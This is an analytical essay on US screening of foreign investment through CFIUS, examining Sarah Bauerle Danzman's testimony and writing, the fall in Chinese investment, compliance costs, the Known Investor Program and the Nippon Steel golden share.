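The first sign is that risky transactions consistently fall under some authority's jurisdiction. FIRRMA extended CFIUS's jurisdiction to many minority stakes but not to some other deals, such as new plants. But jurisdiction is of little use if CFIUS learns of a deal too late. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2026), a think tank that favors tougher policy on China, gives the example of the insurer Wright USA. CFIUS began to look at the deal only after the Chinese group Fosun had obtained access to Wright's records on tens of thousands of American intelligence officials.

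She also wants agencies to handle cases consistently and efficiently. Nobody outside the government can check whether CFIUS treats similar deals alike. As for speed, in 2025 CFIUS cleared 67 percent of transactions within the 30 days allowed for a declaration or the first 45 days allowed for a notice, not counting days when funding had lapsed. Notices that went to investigation took 83 days on average, but parties refiled 51 notices, so the average understates how long the hardest deals took. She told the House Committee on Financial Services that the difficulty of recruiting experts in emerging technologies came up often during her year working on CFIUS cases. In 2025 the Treasury set up an office of scientists, engineers and data specialists to help with reviews.

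Her own testimony was discouraging about whether companies understand their obligations and can meet them without undue burden. She said, without giving figures, that compliance burdens had risen "tremendously", particularly for private equity and venture investors, and she urged the Treasury to keep explaining the rules to venture investors.

Another sign is active collaboration by allies. The spread of screening laws recorded in PRISM is encouraging, and CFIUS reports that in 2025 the United States obtained investment security commitments in trade agreements with some countries for the first time. But these developments don't settle her earlier doubt about whether enough allies will agree with Washington on which deals are risky.

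The last two signs are that the United States remains a top destination for foreign investment, especially in advanced industries, and that its companies stay at the technological frontier. Jonathan Samford, who heads a trade group for foreign companies with American operations, testified at the same hearing that investment from friendly countries had grown strongly since 2018. His figures cover all investment, not just the industries she named. Both signs also depend on much besides CFIUS, including taxes, research funding and the size of the market. Congress could use them to notice that something had gone wrong, but not to establish that screening was the reason.

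### Did screening drive Chinese investors away?

The most visible change since FIRRMA is that new Chinese investment has nearly disappeared. Reissaus, citing the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that tracks Chinese deals, told the committee that Chinese spending in the United States had been negligible since 2018. Samford said Chinese investment had fallen by only about 15 percent since the law passed, and made up less than 1 percent of foreign direct investment in the United States. He was probably measuring the accumulated total, which falls more slowly than new spending.

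Most of the fall came before FIRRMA's main provisions took effect in February 2020, so the law does not explain it well. CFIUS may still have contributed under the old law. Bauerle Danzman's table shows 30 abandoned deals in 2017 and 26 in 2018, up from 12 in 2016. Investors could also see what Congress was preparing.

Beijing was also restricting money leaving the country, and it tightened its controls on overseas acquisitions from late 2016, more than a year before FIRRMA passed. The trade war that began in 2018 gave Chinese companies another reason not to invest in the United States. Reissaus himself noted that Chinese investment was historically low around the world in 2024, which American screening alone can hardly explain. But other countries had strengthened their own screening laws, and Chinese investment in the United States was lower still, "barely visible" in his words. Screening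 most likely contributed to a decline that Chinese policy had already started, though these figures don't show how much of the decline it caused.

A fall in investment also would not prove that screening had made the country safer, because some of the missing deals would have been harmless and Chinese companies that wanted American technology could look for it elsewhere. Bauerle Danzman lists no publication devoted to the causes of the decline. Her related statistical work with Meunier examines how Chinese investment is associated with the screening laws that countries adopt.

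Chinese investors still filed 33 notices with CFIUS in 2025, more than investors from any other country. Repeated filings inflate that number, and when CFIUS counts each transaction once, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada lead. Chinese investors also filed the most notices in 2023, so some of the record number of refilings between 2021 and 2023 were probably theirs. This complicates Reissaus's inference that, because Chinese investment had dropped, the refilings were a sign that delays were increasingly falling on allies.

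Better evidence would require the confidential case files. Congress gets a classified version of the annual report, but the public sees totals that can't show how many blocked deals were harmless or how many cleared deals later caused damage. Lawsuits are unlikely to provide this information because judges do not review the substance of these decisions.

Researchers can get around some of this secrecy by studying what companies choose to disclose. Bauerle Danzman has received small grants to study who files with CFIUS and which deals survive, and to analyze regulatory uncertainty in companies' securities filings. She also has a paper with three co-authors, "Signaling, Compliance, and Learning in CFIUS M&A Reviews", which she still listed in December 2025 as either in preparation or under review. The title suggests that it looks at how companies respond to the committee's behavior.

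## What screening costs, and what happens when reviews become bargains

Most foreign investors pose no threat but still have to deal with the screening rules, which also burden the American companies that want their money. Bauerle Danzman identifies four costs but doesn't quantify them.

One cost is compliance work. In her 2025 testimony, Bauerle Danzman said that complicated and escalating export controls were adding to the burden on private equity and venture investors. A foreign fund that wants a small stake and a board seat in a chip start-up needs lawyers to work out whether the technology requires an export license and who counts as an owner of the fund. Venture funds make many small investments, so the fees are high relative to each stake. Delay can do more harm than the fees. Brian Reissaus, the former senior CFIUS official, told the House Committee on Financial Services that start-ups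 often need capital quickly. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* reports that some practitioners advise companies to allow five to six months from filing to completion. A start-up short of cash may have to take a worse offer from an American investor.

Frequent rule changes add uncertainty because investors commit money for years without knowing which rules will apply when they want to increase their stakes or sell. Bauerle Danzman also opposes applying new rules retroactively, because this would make investors doubt that the government will respect their property rights.

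Compliance costs and uncertainty can make finance scarcer for American technology firms. If fewer foreign investors bid, founders have to accept lower prices or go without funding. In her testimony, Bauerle Danzman warns generally that overregulation reduces investment, but she does not describe this effect on start-ups.

The fourth drawback is a loss of trust among allies. The United States cannot by itself keep advanced technology from China, because companies in other countries make much of the necessary equipment. In *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026), an essay for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, Bauerle Danzman gives the example of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip manufacturing machines, which makes nearly 30 percent of its sales to Chinese customers. The Dutch government has to be willing to let ASML lose some of that business, and it has less reason to do so for a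 partner it doesn't trust.

### What happened to takeovers when countries began screening

*Mild Deglobalization* (Eichenauer and Wang 2024), a working paper from the Kiel Institute, a German economic research institute, is the best available test of how screening affects investment. It covers cross-border mergers and acquisitions in 43 EU and OECD countries from 2007 to 2022, in sectors chosen using an early version of Bauerle Danzman and Meunier's PRISM data. Because countries started screening different sectors in different years, Eichenauer and Wang could compare the change in deals in a newly screened sector with the change in unscreened sectors of the same country, and in the same sector in countries that weren't screening it. This rules out explanations such as a recession in one country or a worldwide boom in one industry.

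Eichenauer and Wang estimate that screening reduced the number of deals in a newly screened sector by 11.7 to 16.0 percent, an average loss of 20 to 27 deals per country. The drop came immediately and faded after two years. The number of deals did not later rise above its old level to make up for the drop, which suggests that investors abandoned some deals for good. Purchases of less than half a company fell, while purchases of half or more increased. They infer that the added costs affect small deals most, which fits Bauerle Danzman's concern about venture investors.

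They are less clear about which investors were responsible. In the abstract, they single out foreign governments, state-owned companies and US firms. But in the introduction, they report declines among investors with and without state ties, and say that no particular type accounts for the result. The US firms are American companies buying abroad, so their retreat is a cost of other countries' screening. Deals between members of the EU and the European Free Trade Association, most of which are exempt from screening, did not fall.

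The estimate includes deals that governments meant to stop. Eichenauer and Wang think the drop is too large for that to fully explain it, but they cannot separate harmful deals from harmless ones. Governments may also have started screening a sector just after a burst of foreign purchases, and some decline would then have followed anyway. Eichenauer and Wang looked for unusual patterns before screening began and found none. Earlier research is mixed. One study they cite found no reduction in foreign investment in 17 OECD countries, while another, which Eichenauer co-wrote, found a reduction in cross-border venture capital in Europe.

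None of this gives a figure for the United States. The 11.7 to 16.0 percent is an average over 43 countries, many of which began screening during the period, while CFIUS could already review a foreign takeover in any sector before 2007. FIRRMA's extension to minority stakes is closer to the changes the study measures, but it took effect in February 2020, just before the pandemic disrupted investment everywhere. The study makes Bauerle Danzman's mechanism more plausible, particularly for small stakes, but it doesn't measure FIRRMA's effect. The effect it does measure fades after two years, which suggests that part of it comes from adjusting to new rules and is a reason to change them less often.

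### Repeat filings and the Known Investor Program

In the United States, the clearest sign of friction is how often parties run out of time and have to refile. Refilings reached a record in 2021 to 2023, exceeding even those of 2016 to 2018, when Chinese investment peaked. Reissaus took this as a sign of growing delays for allies. CSIS reports that parties refiled roughly a quarter of all transactions in 2024, and names staffing, coordination between agencies and political influence as possible causes.

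The Treasury's main remedy is the Known Investor Program, which it announced in May 2025. CFIUS would collect information from frequent foreign investors before they have a deal to file, so that it could review their deals faster. Under the draft terms, an investor would need to have had at least three transactions cleared in the past three years and expect to file again within 12 months. It would also need a clean record with the committee and limited ties to adversary countries. For example, an investor from one of those countries could not hold an interest of more than 10 percent in it or have the right to appoint its directors.

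The Treasury has been testing the program since 2025 with a small number of investors, whose names are confidential, and asked for public comments in February 2026. In September an official said the US expected to introduce it in 2027, as Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*.

The benefit may be modest. Information about the investor helps officials judge the threat, but not the vulnerability or the consequence, which depend on the American business. Officials also already know an investor with three recent clearances well, so CSIS notes that the extra paperwork may not be worthwhile. A small venture fund that files once every few years would not qualify, and would gain only if the program gave officials more time for cases outside it.

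Bauerle Danzman does not discuss the program in her testimony, but in *A tool is not a strategy* (2025), an article in the *Journal of International Economic Law*, she discusses the fast track that President Trump's February 2025 memorandum promised. She points out that the fast track was for investors from partner countries who refrain from investing in or with Chinese entities. This condition resembles, in a mild form, the choice that the weaponized CFIUS described in her 2021 chapter would force on companies. It is milder because the program offers faster reviews rather than access itself, so an investor can decline without being shut out.

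### Five principles for Congress

Bauerle Danzman's own recommendations are broader. She told Congress in 2025 that investment security policy should be:

- clear, so that investors know their obligations and the rules do not keep changing
- consistent, so that officials decide on the facts and political connections neither help nor hurt
- contained, so that the government intervenes only for a narrow set of national security reasons
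- collaborative, because controls that allies share are more effective and cheaper to enforce
- curious, so that the government keeps checking whether its restrictions work and reverses those that don't

Bauerle Danzman wants limits on the terms of mitigation agreements as well as on which deals the committee reviews. She wants conditions to be proportional to the risk the committee has identified. If a foreign buyer acquires a firm that runs federal computer networks, for example, requiring separate systems for the federal work addresses a specific danger, while a promise to keep the firm's headquarters in Ohio probably doesn't. She told the House Committee on Financial Services that there was "a sense" that some recent agreements included obligations that had more to do with economic competitiveness, though she would not discuss particular transactions. She was most wary of such terms when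 the company was not directly part of the defense supply chain.

She uses France as an example of where this can lead. In May 2025, she wrote for the Atlantic Council that France had attached conditions to 53 percent of the deals it authorized in 2022. Long-lasting conditions are also expensive for the government, since officials have to keep checking them. Trump made a similar complaint in his memorandum and called for concrete actions that companies could finish within a set time.

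Bauerle Danzman asks for regular cost-benefit analysis. If measures of innovation fell, Congress would work with industry to find out why and be prepared to change course. This is sensible, but the costs are easier to measure than the benefits. Companies can count legal fees and lost funding, and they have good reason to report them. The benefits are mostly prevented harms, and the evidence for them is in classified files. An analysis based on public data would tend to favor loosening the rules, so Congress would need analysts with access to the case files. In her testimony, she does not say who should do this work or how they should value a prevented transfer of technology.

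### Nippon Steel and the golden share

The case that most tested these principles involved a Japanese buyer rather than a Chinese one. In December 2023 Nippon Steel agreed to buy US Steel for about $14.1 billion, a 40 percent premium over its stock price. In *The US Steel deal is a test of friendshoring* (2024), Bauerle Danzman saw the purchase as a test of whether the US government was serious about moving supply chains to friendly countries. President Biden opposed the deal in 2024, an election year. That September, in *Biden blocking Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel puts 'friendshoring' and more at risk* (2024), she warned that it is very hard to return a regulator to technocratic work once it has been politicized.

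Biden blocked the deal on January 3, 2025, after the committee failed to agree on whether it posed a security risk. In *Biden's blocked US Steel deal carries big risks* (2025), Bauerle Danzman argued that he had contradicted his own policy. His 2022 order on CFIUS directed the committee to consider critical supply chains, but the list it relied on did not include steel. The order also directed the committee to consider suppliers in allied countries. Chinese companies made almost 60 percent of the world's steel and American companies less than 6 percent, so she thought the United States needed Japan's help to compete.

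She also worried about the precedent for lobbying. Cleveland-Cliffs, an Ohio steelmaker whose lower bid US Steel had rejected, was widely understood to have lobbied against Nippon. If such lobbying could work, other companies might ask the government to stop their competitors' deals, and a future president might threaten companies that had not praised him or donated to his campaign.

President Trump, who had also opposed the purchase, approved it in June 2025 on new terms. Nippon agreed to invest $11 billion in US Steel, maintain its American production capacity and put US citizens on its board and in key management positions. The government received a "golden share", a stake that carries powers out of proportion to its size. Brazil has one in the aircraft maker Embraer, and Britain has used them to keep influence over companies it privatized.

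In *Did Trump effectively nationalize US Steel with his 'golden share'?* (2025), Bauerle Danzman answered no, because the government had not taken equity from the owners, would receive no dividends and would not run the company day to day. But she concluded that the government now controlled US Steel, since the president could veto decisions on matters such as investment. She doubted that he could enforce everything he had obtained. For example, if demand for steel collapsed and Nippon stopped investing, a veto would not make Nippon spend money it didn't have.

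Her most explicit argument about the cost of finance also concerns the golden share. Shareholders will pay less for a company's shares if they cannot control its strategy, even if the government takes none of the profits. If golden shares became common, financing would cost more and American companies would be less attractive to investors. She asked CFIUS and the president to publish guidance on when they would demand a golden share, and said they should do so very rarely. An article for the Council on Foreign Relations was harsher, calling it unprecedented to impose measures unrelated to national security.

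Her prediction about allies is harder to confirm. Nippon accepted the terms and completed the purchase, and Japanese investors were among the leading filers with CFIUS in 2025. The Netherlands tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment in April 2025, three months after Biden's decision. One blocked deal evidently did not end cooperation. But she was warning about what would happen if such treatment became normal, and two years is a short time to judge that.

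### When economic strength is a security interest

Biden defended his decision by saying that the country needed major American companies to hold most of its steelmaking capacity. His general point can hold even if he was wrong about Nippon, because an army needs steel, and a country that lets an industry disappear may not be able to rebuild it during a war. CSIS considers the argument for including economic security in CFIUS reviews strong, but warns that the process could become politicized.

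Bauerle Danzman concedes part of this. In her testimony, she calls China's overcapacity and its capture of critical supply chains a problem for both national security and competitiveness, and she wants guardrails partly to prevent a "fundamental diminishment of our productive capacity". In her May 2025 article, she accepted that concern about supply chains had "substantially blurred the line" between industrial policy and security. Her case for openness also depends on the connection between industry and military power.

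So she cannot exclude economic strength from national security altogether. Her position is better understood as requiring the government to show that this buyer, by acquiring this company, was likely to leave the country with less of the capacity it needs. Nippon was offering to modernize old mills, so on the facts she cites the purchase would have increased that capacity. A buyer that planned to close the mills and import steel would be a harder case for her. The government could also support an industry openly with subsidies, as it did for semiconductors through the CHIPS and Science Act, which she describes approvingly in her 2026 essay. Subsidies cost taxpayers money, but they apply to an industry by published rules, whether or not a foreigner wants to buy one of its companies.

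### Foreign investment as a bargaining chip

A month after Trump approved the Nippon deal, Representative Joyce Beatty, a Democrat, asked Bauerle Danzman about his handling of prominent cases. Bauerle Danzman replied that "national security is not a bargaining chip in any trade negotiation". A tariff concession does not make a dangerous deal safe, and the government should not delay a harmless deal to get one. She added that elected officials should not comment on deals before the committee has finished reviewing them.

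The other three witnesses did not take up Beatty's question. Two Republicans, Andy Barr and Young Kim, blamed the Biden administration for politicizing the Nippon case, and Barr said that Trump had corrected this by following a proper second review. Bauerle Danzman criticizes both presidents, Biden for announcing his opposition before the analysis was complete and Trump for announcing a celebratory rally along with the agreement.

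In *A tool is not a strategy*, Bauerle Danzman places this change in a longer history, arguing that recent administrations have used similar tools for different ends. FIRRMA, which Trump signed in his first term, tightened screening but kept investment generally free. It applied to investors from all countries and funded efforts to help allies build their own screening systems. Biden's administration mostly respected the limits of CFIUS's authority. For example, it accepted that the committee had no jurisdiction over a Chinese-backed battery plant in Michigan, and it worked with Congress on a separate law for TikTok. She treats the Nippon Steel case as the important exception.

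She sees the second Trump administration as a sharper break. The February 2025 memorandum welcomes passive investment from any country but sets a presumption against any Chinese investment that is not passive. She is more concerned by its reasoning, which presents foreign investors as instruments of their governments and considers only what their money can do for American power. She calls this "expansionary mercantilism", the use of trade and investment to dominate other states. The article also lists FIRRMA among the tools of a first-term strategy of "weaponization", which fits poorly with her 2021 argument that CFIUS mostly did not work that way. She criticizes the first term more strongly for its export restrictions on named companies.

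By June 2026 she thought even mercantilism was too generous a description of the administration's policy. *A Strategy of Extraction* opens with the agreement that let Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips to China in return for a share of the revenue, and argues that the administration now prefers private deals to general rules. Her description of foreign capital as "tribute" is the part most relevant to inbound investment. South Korea, an ally, faced conditions for buying advanced chips that included investing in American data centers. A government that needs to show off such investments has a reason to approve them quickly, whatever the reviewers find, and investors learn to seek favor with the White House.

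Bauerle Danzman argues that companies in this position will move money from research to lobbying, and notes that Nvidia's spending on federal lobbying rose nearly sevenfold between 2024 and 2025. The increase shows that Nvidia wanted more influence, but not that its research suffered, because lobbying costs very little compared with the research budget of a company that size. Her evidence that the administration is weakening its own agencies comes from the Commerce Department, where officials who worked on technology restrictions have left or been reassigned. At CFIUS, by contrast, the Treasury has added technical experts.

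Some later evidence also suggests that the bargaining has limits. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed broad new prohibitions on American investment in Chinese technology, and Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* concluded that competition with China would restrain Trump's deal-making. The proposed rule covers investment leaving the United States, so it is only indirect evidence of how the administration will treat investment coming in.

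The still undefined "Board of Investment" with China, which Bauerle Danzman's essay does not mention, could test her principles more directly. It would not conflict with them if it only exchanged information. But if it promised approval for particular Chinese investments as part of a trade settlement, CFIUS would have to review deals whose outcome the president had already negotiated.
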